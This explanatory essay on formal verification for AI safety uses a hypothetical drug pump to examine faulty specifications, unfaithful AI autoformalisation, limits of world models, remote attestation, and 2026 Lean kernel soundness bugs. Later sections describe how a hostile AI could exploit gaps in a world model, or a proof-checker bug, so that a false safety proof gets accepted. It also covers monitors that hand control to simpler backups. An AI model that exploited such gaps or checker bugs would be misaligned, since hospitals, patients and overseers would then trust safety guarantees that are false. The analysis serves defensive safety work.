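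### Repairing the rule

The doctors presumably meant any 60 minutes. Write tᵢ for the time, in minutes, at which the gate released dose i. The repaired specification is

for every n ≥ 1, the sum of dᵢ over all i ≤ n with tᵢ > tₙ − 60 is at most 10.

At each release, the gate now adds up everything it has released in the previous 60 minutes, so it has to store the time and size of each recent dose instead of a single total.

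The new rule also keeps the drug level safe in the patient model if the patient starts with no drug in the body. Doses from the last hour contribute at most 10 units. Doses from the hour before have halved at least once, so they contribute at most 5, and the limit halves again for each earlier hour. The total is therefore at most 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 units.

But the pump would also obey this rule if it gave no drug at all. If the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure, that could be fatal. The hospital could add a minimum of 2 units an hour, but then the rule would forbid stopping the drug for a patient who reacts badly to it. People find flaws like these by thinking about patients, because checking the original proof would not reveal them.

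### What people still have to check in mathematics

Even in mathematics, people have to check that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Specifications should be easiest to get right there, because mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem means.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard responded on Xena with four questions to ask before trusting a claim that Lean has checked a theorem. He first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, then whether the code compiles. Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, had asked the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library about similar checks: that the kernel accepts the proof, that the proof uses no extra axioms, that the theorem is in the finished library, and that its statement is the expected one. Software can do most of these checks,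 but somebody who understands the mathematics has to judge whether the statement says what was meant.

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a well-formed statement doesn't have to be true, but no proof of it would compile.

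Trying to prove a statement that is too strong therefore tends to reveal the error. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. If the statement excluded zero but covered only values of n divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof of a much easier theorem, which Fermat himself could prove.

Some statements also take a long time to read. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers and powers, so its statement fits on one line, although its formal proof runs to millions of lines. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, takes much longer to state. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of it in October 2026. According to Buzzard, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library and cover all the sporadic groups, the exceptional ones that fit into no regular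 family. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against some errors. If the list left out a group, that group would be a counterexample to the theorem. But if a faulty definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and the proof could still succeed.

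Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the main result. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results that came with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that many still needed checking, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

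### A misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture

A deliberately misleading statement can pass every automatic check. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) started from the claim that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. He then replaced the condition p + q = n with (p + q) − n = 0.

With ordinary subtraction, the two conditions are the same. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean returns 0 when the answer would be negative. The new condition therefore holds whenever p + q is *at most* n, and the primes 3 and 3 always satisfy it. For n = 20, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0 and accepts the pair, although 3 + 3 is not 20.

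Karazoupis submitted this with a proof, and all six kernel checks correctly accepted it, since the statement he submitted is true. He then used ordinary arithmetic to test the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, and the pair gave the wrong sum for all of them except 6.

Anyone who knows how Lean subtracts could spot this trick in a short file, but it would be much harder to find in a definition several thousand lines from the theorem.

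### How often AI mistranslates

AI systems make similar mistakes unprompted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark that tests autoformalisation systems on deliberately wrong mathematics. The input was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. One system translated the claim but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. All the specially trained systems in the test made silent changes of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements did so most.

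In another study they cite, an AI agent wrote Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics. Of these, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. A developer who checked only whether the statements compiled would have greatly overestimated how often the agent was faithful.

Whole books are harder still. Hales lists Meta's May 2026 translation of large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks among the milestones of autoformalisation. But one Lean user looked at a book in which Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that the proved parts of an algebraic geometry book were exactly the parts already in Lean's library. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AIs.

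### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), who recount the Meta case in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because texts can contain hidden assumptions. Suppose a textbook gives an equation that involves n and some unknowns, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

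The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no such N. Lean can still accept a translation, because its standard operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. N is then 0, r is 1, and the remark becomes 4 = 4.

Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator to recognise such cases and decline to translate them. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The device could determine whether the equation has a solution for any one value of n, but the translator has to know whether the equation lacks a solution for at least one of infinitely many values. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and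 "there exists" make the problem harder without limit.

Like Turing's theorem, this result rules out a single procedure that is right in every case. A translator can still handle particular texts correctly and answer "don't know" when it can't tell. It could also state the hidden assumption, by adding "if such an n exists" or by requiring a separate proof that it does. The pump's rule has no such problem, because a sum of finitely many doses always exists. Since the proof relies on very hard questions about equations, it doesn't show how often a translator will get an ordinary requirement wrong. Bastounis and colleagues call trustworthy translation a major open problem and plan to publish work on it.

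Bastounis and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a solution can break down in finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, but they found that the two don't correspond. In one place, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method.

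They show how this can happen with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof established the claim, but it didn't show that the original argument was right.

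Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, and dispute only whether it verifies the reasoning in the paper. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from that reasoning or reuse its intermediate results. For someone who needs only the guarantee, such as a hospital using the pump, it is enough that the theorem states the right property and has a valid proof.

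### Sixteen bug fixes and no proof of correctness

Programs often lack even an agreed informal specification. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case reported by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 submissions that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

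Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it doesn't show that the code is correct. The AI read the program and wrote its own description of it in a formal language. If that description left out, for example, what happens after an error, a proof about the description could be valid and the program could still fail.

In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers and uses a published method called Raft to keep them consistent. Claude returned essentially the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual program.

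Mistakes in the description do less damage when people are only looking for bugs, because a programmer can confirm each suspected bug in the real code. A claim that the program has no bugs can't be checked this way.

Conventional translation software, like the kind Klaus and colleagues used for their cryptographic code, is more reliable here. If it mistranslates a feature of a language, engineers can correct the translation rule once, which fixes it for every program that uses the rule. They can also run the program and its formal description on the same large set of generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some errors with little effort, but it only tests whether the description matches the program, so the results will still agree if both contain the clock-hour rule.

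### Catching a wrong specification

One remedy is to try to prove consequences that the specification should have. The doctors would expect the pump's rule to imply that no patient gets more than 10 units in any ten minutes. Someone who tried to derive this from the clock-hour rule would fail, and a solver could return the doses at 9:55 and 10:05 as a counterexample.

It also helps to look for consequences that the specification should *not* have. A lecture from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, recommends checking whether a theorem's assumptions can ever hold, which would have exposed the impossible assumption that 3ˣ = 5 for a natural number x. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, partly automates such an audit with a program that lists the axioms a proof uses, looks for forbidden proof methods, searches for counterexamples, and scores how well the formal statement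 matches the original. But people still have to think of the consequences they expect, and a team worried only about overdoses might never check whether the rule guarantees a minimum dose.

A second remedy is to test the specification on examples. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) translates descriptions of software into rules that a computer can evaluate on particular inputs and outputs. It doesn't assume that there is one authoritative translation, because ordinary language is ambiguous. For the pump, doctors could judge a few dose histories without reading any logic:

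| What happens | Clock-hour rule | 60-minute rule | Doctors' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units at 9:10 and 6 at 9:40 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unacceptable |
| 10 units at 9:55 and 10 at 10:05 | Allowed | Forbidden | Unacceptable |
| 5 units at 9:10, 5 at 9:50 and 5 at 10:15 | Allowed | Allowed | Acceptable |
| Nothing all day, for a patient who needs 2 units an hour | Allowed | Allowed | Unacceptable |

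The second row shows the flaw in the original rule, and the fourth shows one that both rules share. Dijkstra's objection to testing applies here too, since no number of examples can prove a specification right. But a few examples can be enough to catch an error that affects most cases. In Karazoupis's experiment, any even number except 6 would have exposed the false version of Goldbach's conjecture.

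Two teams could also formalise the same requirement independently and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. If one team wrote the clock-hour rule and the other the 60-minute rule, the proof would fail and reveal that the rules differ on the doses around 10:00. It is unclear how many errors this catches in practice. Two copies of the same AI may well make the same mistake, and so may two engineers who read the same vague sentence. For example, both versions of the pump's rule lack a minimum dose, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

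The remaining option is for people to read the specification, which works well when it is short. Lean's users quickly found the errors in Meta's textbooks this way, and Bursuc and colleagues found the faulty specifications in their own benchmark. AI can do only some of the reading so far. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for the Verus verifier in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. At that rate, if 40 specifications in 100 were faulty, 10 would be missed.

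As AI takes over the search for proofs, people can spend more time checking that specifications say what was meant. In a 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann argues that trust will come to rest on specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is funding tools to help people audit both by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Some mathematicians want human scrutiny to go further. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Nobody can study every proof AI now produces, which is a good reason to start by checking the statements.

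### When people disagree about what they mean

These methods all compare a specification with what somebody intended. Everyone agrees on what Goldbach's conjecture means, but other requirements depend on choices that the original wording leaves open. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) points out that researchers have no shared, precise definition of a faithful translation. It argues that any formalisation is relative to a vocabulary, the intended meanings of its terms, and a background theory. For instance, "dose" might cover only what the pump delivers, or also the tablets that the patient takes by mouth, though the doctors could quickly agree on which they mean.

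"Harm" is more difficult. Suppose a dying patient is in severe pain, and a dose large enough to relieve it might shorten their life by a day. The patient may think withholding the drug is the greater harm, while a relative or doctor may think the opposite. They could disagree even if they agreed on every medical fact. An AI could formalise either view correctly, and the pump could come with a valid proof that it meets that specification.

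Dalrymple's sample specification avoids some of these arguments by counting only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, and Ammann's thesis gives a similar example. But the fatal underdose would not count as harm under such a rule. If the AI gives no drug and the patient dies, the outcome is the same as if the AI had done nothing. The hospital could use normal treatment as the baseline instead, but somebody would then have to define normal treatment.

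Ammann treats the choice of acceptable risks as partly a social question. The programme aims to find ways for the people affected to deliberate about safety specifications, and mathematical methods for combining their preferences when they disagree. A hospital could use such a process to choose a definition of harm that most of its patients and staff accept as fair. But those who had argued for a different definition could still reasonably believe the pump was harming people.

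## Does a proof about a model hold for the physical world?

Suppose the hospital adopts the 60-minute rule, and its pump comes with a valid proof that the gate never releases more than 10 units in any 60 minutes. But the motor is worn and pushes out 1.3 units of drug for each unit the gate releases, so the patient gets 13 units when the gate releases 10. If the body halves the drug level every hour, the level can now climb towards 13 + 6.5 + 3.25 + … = 26 units, which is above the danger threshold of 20.

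The proof contains no error. It counts the units the gate releases, and the world model assumes the motor delivers exactly that amount. Every guarantee that a physical system is safe likewise depends on its model being right. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the model, but people have to measure real pumps and patients to find out whether the model is right.

### Dickson's five limitations

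Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this "if" rules out strong guarantees against the main dangers of AI, at least in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out failures from bugs in the landing software, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

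He set out five limitations:

1. Nobody will get strong proofs about how an AI behaves in the physical world, only about rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.
2. Most of the serious threats are too complicated to model.
3. Nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough.
4. AI will not help much with modelling until it is so capable that the help comes too late.
5. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them.

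Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order, which Tegmark and Omohundro would let run only with a proof of safety. He answered that the only way to predict exactly how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the whole body would also need a detailed starting description of it. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes.

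Hatfield-Dodds made a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that someone who supplies a world model, a specification and a verifier hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because they still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He thought proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

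### Models that overestimate the danger

Engineers routinely work with imperfect models. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro pointed out that every engineering discipline has ways to simplify the world enough for people to solve its problems. Chip designers, for instance, follow design rules that make their chips behave very reliably.

Ammann adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model only puts a temperature below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. A proof of safety needs a model that allows for everything that can really happen, though it may also allow for things that can't. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people in the same way. The model would list a set of things a person might do, without predicting which they will do, and the verifier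 would have to show that the system is safe for all of them.

Engineers could test many worn pump motors. If none delivers more than 1.4 times the intended amount, they might assume that a motor can deliver anything from 0 to 1.5 times that amount, and that the ratio can change from dose to dose. To keep the patient's dose to 10 units in any 60 minutes, the gate must then release at most 10/1.5, or about 6.7 units, in that time. With the worn motor from the start of this section, the patient would get at most 8.7 units.

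The same approach deals with most of Dickson's third limitation. The earlier proof about the patient's drug level assumed that there was no drug in the body at the start. The hospital may not know the true amount, but it only needs to be sure that the amount is at most 10 units. If the pump delivers no more than 10 units in any 60 minutes, the level never exceeds 20, because it is at most 10 + 10 in the first hour, 10 + 5 + 5 in the second, and so on.

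Cautious assumptions can leave some patients with too little of the drug, though. Some patients have poor kidneys and may clear only a quarter of the drug each hour. To keep their level below 20, the pump must deliver at most 5 units an hour, because 5 + 3.75 + 2.8 + … = 20. Allowing for a worn motor as well lowers the gate's limit to 3.3 units. A patient with healthy kidneys and a new pump who needs 8 units an hour would get less than half of that.

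Hatfield-Dodds, also commenting on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find bounds of this kind that are correct and tight enough to be useful. That view is too pessimistic for a pump, but much more plausible for people's minds. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology. A third suggested assuming that manipulating a person takes at least some minimum number of bits of information, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for that minimum.

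### When the model leaves something out

Wide safety margins don't help if the model has the wrong structure. Suppose a seal breaks and the drug runs into the patient's vein while the motor is off. The amount delivered then no longer depends on what the gate released, so a proof that allows for 1.5 times that release, or any other multiple, gives no protection. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, warns that conservative estimates are not enough for this reason. A risk assessment can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. A proof checker removes nearly all the danger of a mistake in the calculations, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the theory or the model.

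Gaps between a model and the physical world are more dangerous when an opponent is looking for them. Engineers learned how much margin a bridge needs from designers who wanted their bridges to stand. A saboteur could look for a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed, and a hostile AI could likewise search for whatever the world model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

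People can prove that a physical event is impossible only according to their model, so this danger remains even if, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, no AI can do what is provably impossible. Ammann limits her proposal for guaranteed safe AI to systems that are dangerous but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification require the system to stay within conditions where current physics is known to be accurate. They concede that even with perfect knowledge of physics, people couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic without also observing facts about human cells.

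They have two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to those who would rely on testing instead, and it gives people a list of assumptions to check, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. The second is that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a verifier's model has to cover every plan, while an attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work.

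Dickson's fourth limitation, that AI's help would come too late, has held up only in part. He granted that AI would get better at finding proofs, and the formal proofs of 2026 show that it has, but he had doubts about modelling. Ammann expected AI to help experts with modelling too, which seems realistic for a pump. But even a very capable AI can't determine how much a worn motor delivers unless somebody measures some worn motors.

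### Two proposals about DNA

Some of the dispute comes from critics and advocates discussing different proposals. Omohundro says that in the proposal he and Tegmark had in mind, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a machine can't make anything else. He says they never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe, so the proof requires no simulation of the human body.

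The critics had some reason to think otherwise. In the original paper, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design would not produce designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues mention both machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens and an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

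Dickson's second limitation doesn't apply to the machine with a list, because comparing a sequence with a list is easy. The board still has to decide what is safe, and scientists have to wait for its approval before making anything new. The proof also doesn't cover what people do with the DNA afterwards.

The limitation still applies to the more ambitious version. Ammann suggests a shortcut that avoids simulating a whole body. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would model whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell surface only about 100 nanometres in radius. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the wider system of defences she would build on it is too hard for now. The test would also miss a danger that Dickson mentions, in which someone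 uses gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells without a virus.

### How doubts about the model weaken the guarantee

Dickson thought most advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe correctly replied that guaranteed safe AI asks only for a limit on the probability of failure, such as Dalrymple's 1 in 10,000. Dickson answered that even a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be little comfort when people are trying to misuse the machine. He is right about that, because someone who could try 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as detailed a model as a guarantee with near certainty. The pump is a counterexample, because engineers can allow for a worn motor without modelling how it wears.

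A probability also gives people a way to include their doubts about the model. Let p be the proved limit on the chance of harm if the model is right, and let m be the chance that the model is wrong. If nobody knows what happens when the model is wrong, they have to assume that harm is then certain. This gives

chance of harm ≤ (1 − m) × p + m.

If p is one in a million and m is 1%, the limit is 1.0001%, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The table shows the effect of improving different parts of the system.

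| Proved limit if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Chance of harm if it is wrong | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 100% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 100% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10% | 0.1001% |

Making the model ten times as reliable, or preventing nine-tenths of the harm when it fails, makes the whole system about ten times as safe, while a proved limit a thousand times stricter hardly changes the system's safety.

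Ord and his co-authors developed this argument for risks that are very unlikely but disastrous, such as an accident at a particle accelerator. They wrote that an expert who calculates a probability is giving the probability "given that their argument is watertight". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that the limit on the total risk depends mostly on the far higher chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

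The chance of an error also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a system is provably safe for n steps according to the model, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the pump's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong each hour, the guaranteed probability of safety is 93% for a month of continuous use but only 42% for a year. One remedy they mention is to deploy an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. For example, the hospital could measure the motor's output once a month.

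No proof supplies m or ε. If a manufacturer has built 200 similar models and two turned out to be wrong, 1% is a reasonable estimate. There would be no such record for the first AI of its kind to run a hospital. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still holds, because people can trust the guarantee only as far as they can trust the evidence for the model.

### Watching for departures from the model

Checking a model while the system runs can reduce the harm from its faults. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler backup if the two differ. Ammann mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and the robot's developers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to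 beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the error. She suggests a monitor could detect when real data departed from the simulation.

Suppose the pump had a sensor that measured how much drug flowed out and raised an alarm when the flow was more than 10% above what the gate released. If the gate released 10 units at once, a pump that delivered 30% too much would give the patient 13 units before anyone could react. If the gate released one unit at a time, the sensor would detect the fault after the first 1.3 units, when the patient had received only 0.3 units too much.

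Monitoring works only for things that somebody measures. The flow sensor can't detect that a patient's kidneys are failing, which would take regular blood tests. The backup must also be able to handle the failure. A slow drip is no help if a seal has broken, so the pump would need a clamp to close the tube. Some systems can't simply stop, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car on the road. An alarm also helps little when the first mistake is irreversible, as it could be if a DNA machine made a dangerous virus.

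Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right that the word "guaranteed" can mislead people, but a guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to monitor the model. If the monitor and backup prevent harm in nine out of ten cases where the model fails, the overall limit falls from about 1% to about 0.1%, as in the last row of the table. Engineers would have to get the nine-in-ten figure mostly from tests.

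### Learned models with measured error

People can write a model of a pump by hand, but a busy warehouse or hospital ward is too complicated. Researchers therefore want AI to learn a model from observations and measure how far the model is from reality. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a plan for doing this. It has no experiments of its own but cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with measurable error.

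A learned model groups many real situations into a smaller number of states. Its error bound limits how much the model and reality can differ in what happens next and in the rewards the AI receives. Even small errors matter because they accumulate. Suppose the model's probability for any event at each step is within 0.1 percentage points of the true one. Over 24 steps, the difference can grow to about 2.4 percentage points. If a verifier proves that the chance of harm over those steps is at most one in a million in the model, the real chance is only guaranteed to be at most about 2.4%.

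Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would require an error of about 4 in a million at each step. This is very hard to show with data alone, because researchers would need more than 700,000 independent trials in which a single kind of mistake never happened to be 95% confident that it is that rare.

Delgrange describes another weakness in present estimates of the model's error. They are conservative, and they often assume that the AI has already explored everywhere or that its data will stay the same. In his example, a delivery robot learns its way around a warehouse by using the main corridor, then finds a short cut that it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the short cut is safe, but forklifts use it. The model's error may be tiny on average but large on the short cut. An AI can therefore end up where its model is wrong without any malice, as the robot does when it chooses the short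 cut because the model makes it look so good.

Delgrange wants the verifier to treat such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data there. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model that fits the data and allows a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement under all of those models. It has worked in small, simple settings, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to more general ones. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.

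### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

Even with a perfect model, an outsider may not know which system is running. A manufacturer could publish a valid proof about one gate program and install another. Dickson, who lists this as his fifth limitation, argues that a buyer can't easily confirm that every wire and transistor in a DNA machine matches the design in the proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections, which leading AI companies are unlikely to accept.

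Ammann's answer is to link the proof to the system by cryptography. One such method is remote attestation, which works roughly like this for the pump:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a chip in the pump.
2. When the pump starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the gate program, a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed the program.
3. The hospital sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
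4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof.

The fingerprint shows which program the chip loaded, provided that the chip works properly and nobody has stolen the key. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest devices that erase their keys when they detect tampering. But the fingerprint covers only the software, so if a technician connected the motor directly to the AI, the chip would still report the correct gate program even though the doses no longer passed through it.

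Attestation also requires the outsider to see the program or trust someone who has. A company that wants to keep its program secret could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a regulator that a program with a particular fingerprint meets the specification, without revealing anything else about the program. Ammann suggests using such proofs between parties that don't trust each other, for example to show that a company did not use more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model.

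Producing a zero-knowledge proof usually takes far more computation than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle for large AI systems. The proof also can't show that the inputs were true. If a faulty sensor reports a heart rate of 72 when the patient's is 46, the company can prove only that the gate handled 72 correctly. In May 2026 Ammann still listed the link between a proof and the running system among the programme's open problems, and wrote that zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware would need further work before they suited systems of this size. Until then, a hospital that wants to know whether the gate really controls the motor has to have someone open the pump and inspect it.

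## Can the program that checks the proofs be trusted?

Someone who opens the pump can see whether the gate controls the motor, but the hospital believes the theorem about the gate only because a kernel accepted its proof. If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of even one contradiction, its approval is worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction. An AI that knew of such a bug could get the kernel to accept a proof that the gate never releases more than 10 units in an hour, or a proof that it always releases 500.

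Tegmark and Omohundro would have let AI write everything except the proof checker. But by October 2026, Lean came with a checker that Anthropic's Claude had written. Lean's developers wanted stronger checkers because AI had become very good at finding bugs in the existing ones.

### Two ways to build a small kernel

Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for instance, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f is such a function and a is a proof of A, the expression f(a) is a proof of B. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of its expression and compares that type with the theorem. Lean stores the whole expression, so anyone can write another checker and run it on the same proof.

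*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes how LCF, a system Robin Milner developed about half a century ago, does without stored proofs. Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which a program can contain a protected type of data called "theorem". Only a few functions, one for each rule of logic, can produce a theorem. One of them takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The rest of the program can do anything else, but it can get a theorem only by calling these functions, so the system doesn't need to store the steps. The proof assistants HOL Light, HOL4 and Paulson's own Isabelle follow this design. Because the steps aren't stored, an outsider who wants to check a result normally has to rerun the program that produced it.

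### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026 experts guided Claude Opus 4.6 in a search for ways to make proof assistants accept a proof of a false statement. Claude found seven in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel. On 22 July a release note from Lean (2026) announced a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to fake a result.

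Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's file had no gaps marked "sorry". The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

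The two checkers failed for unrelated reasons (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The official kernel converts certain complicated data types into simpler ones, and it never checked the parts of the original definition that disappeared in the conversion. Nanoda did check those parts, but when an expression picked one component out of a structured object, the old version of nanoda didn't check that the expression named the right type of object. Kumar's file exploited both gaps.

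Jeremy Chen had already reported the gap in nanoda, and the latest version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. This bug was more serious than Hulin's. In that day's release note, Lean (2026) warned that the bug worked even against comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

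The developers then looked for more bugs, with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI and an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found more in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. On 24 August de Moura published a second postmortem, about this wider search. According to Lean's later release notes, which list the fixes, some of the bugs would have got past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

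People who write proofs in the normal way were unlikely to run into these bugs. The ones in de Moura's first postmortem require metaprogramming, in which code builds a definition and sends it straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have rejected it. The danger is an author who cheats on purpose. Breitner, who helps develop Lean, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

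That is reassuring about present models, but people might not notice if an AI cheated successfully. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts, who will look for the trick. A false proof that a hospital's new gate is safe would attract far fewer, because everyone would expect the theorem to be true.

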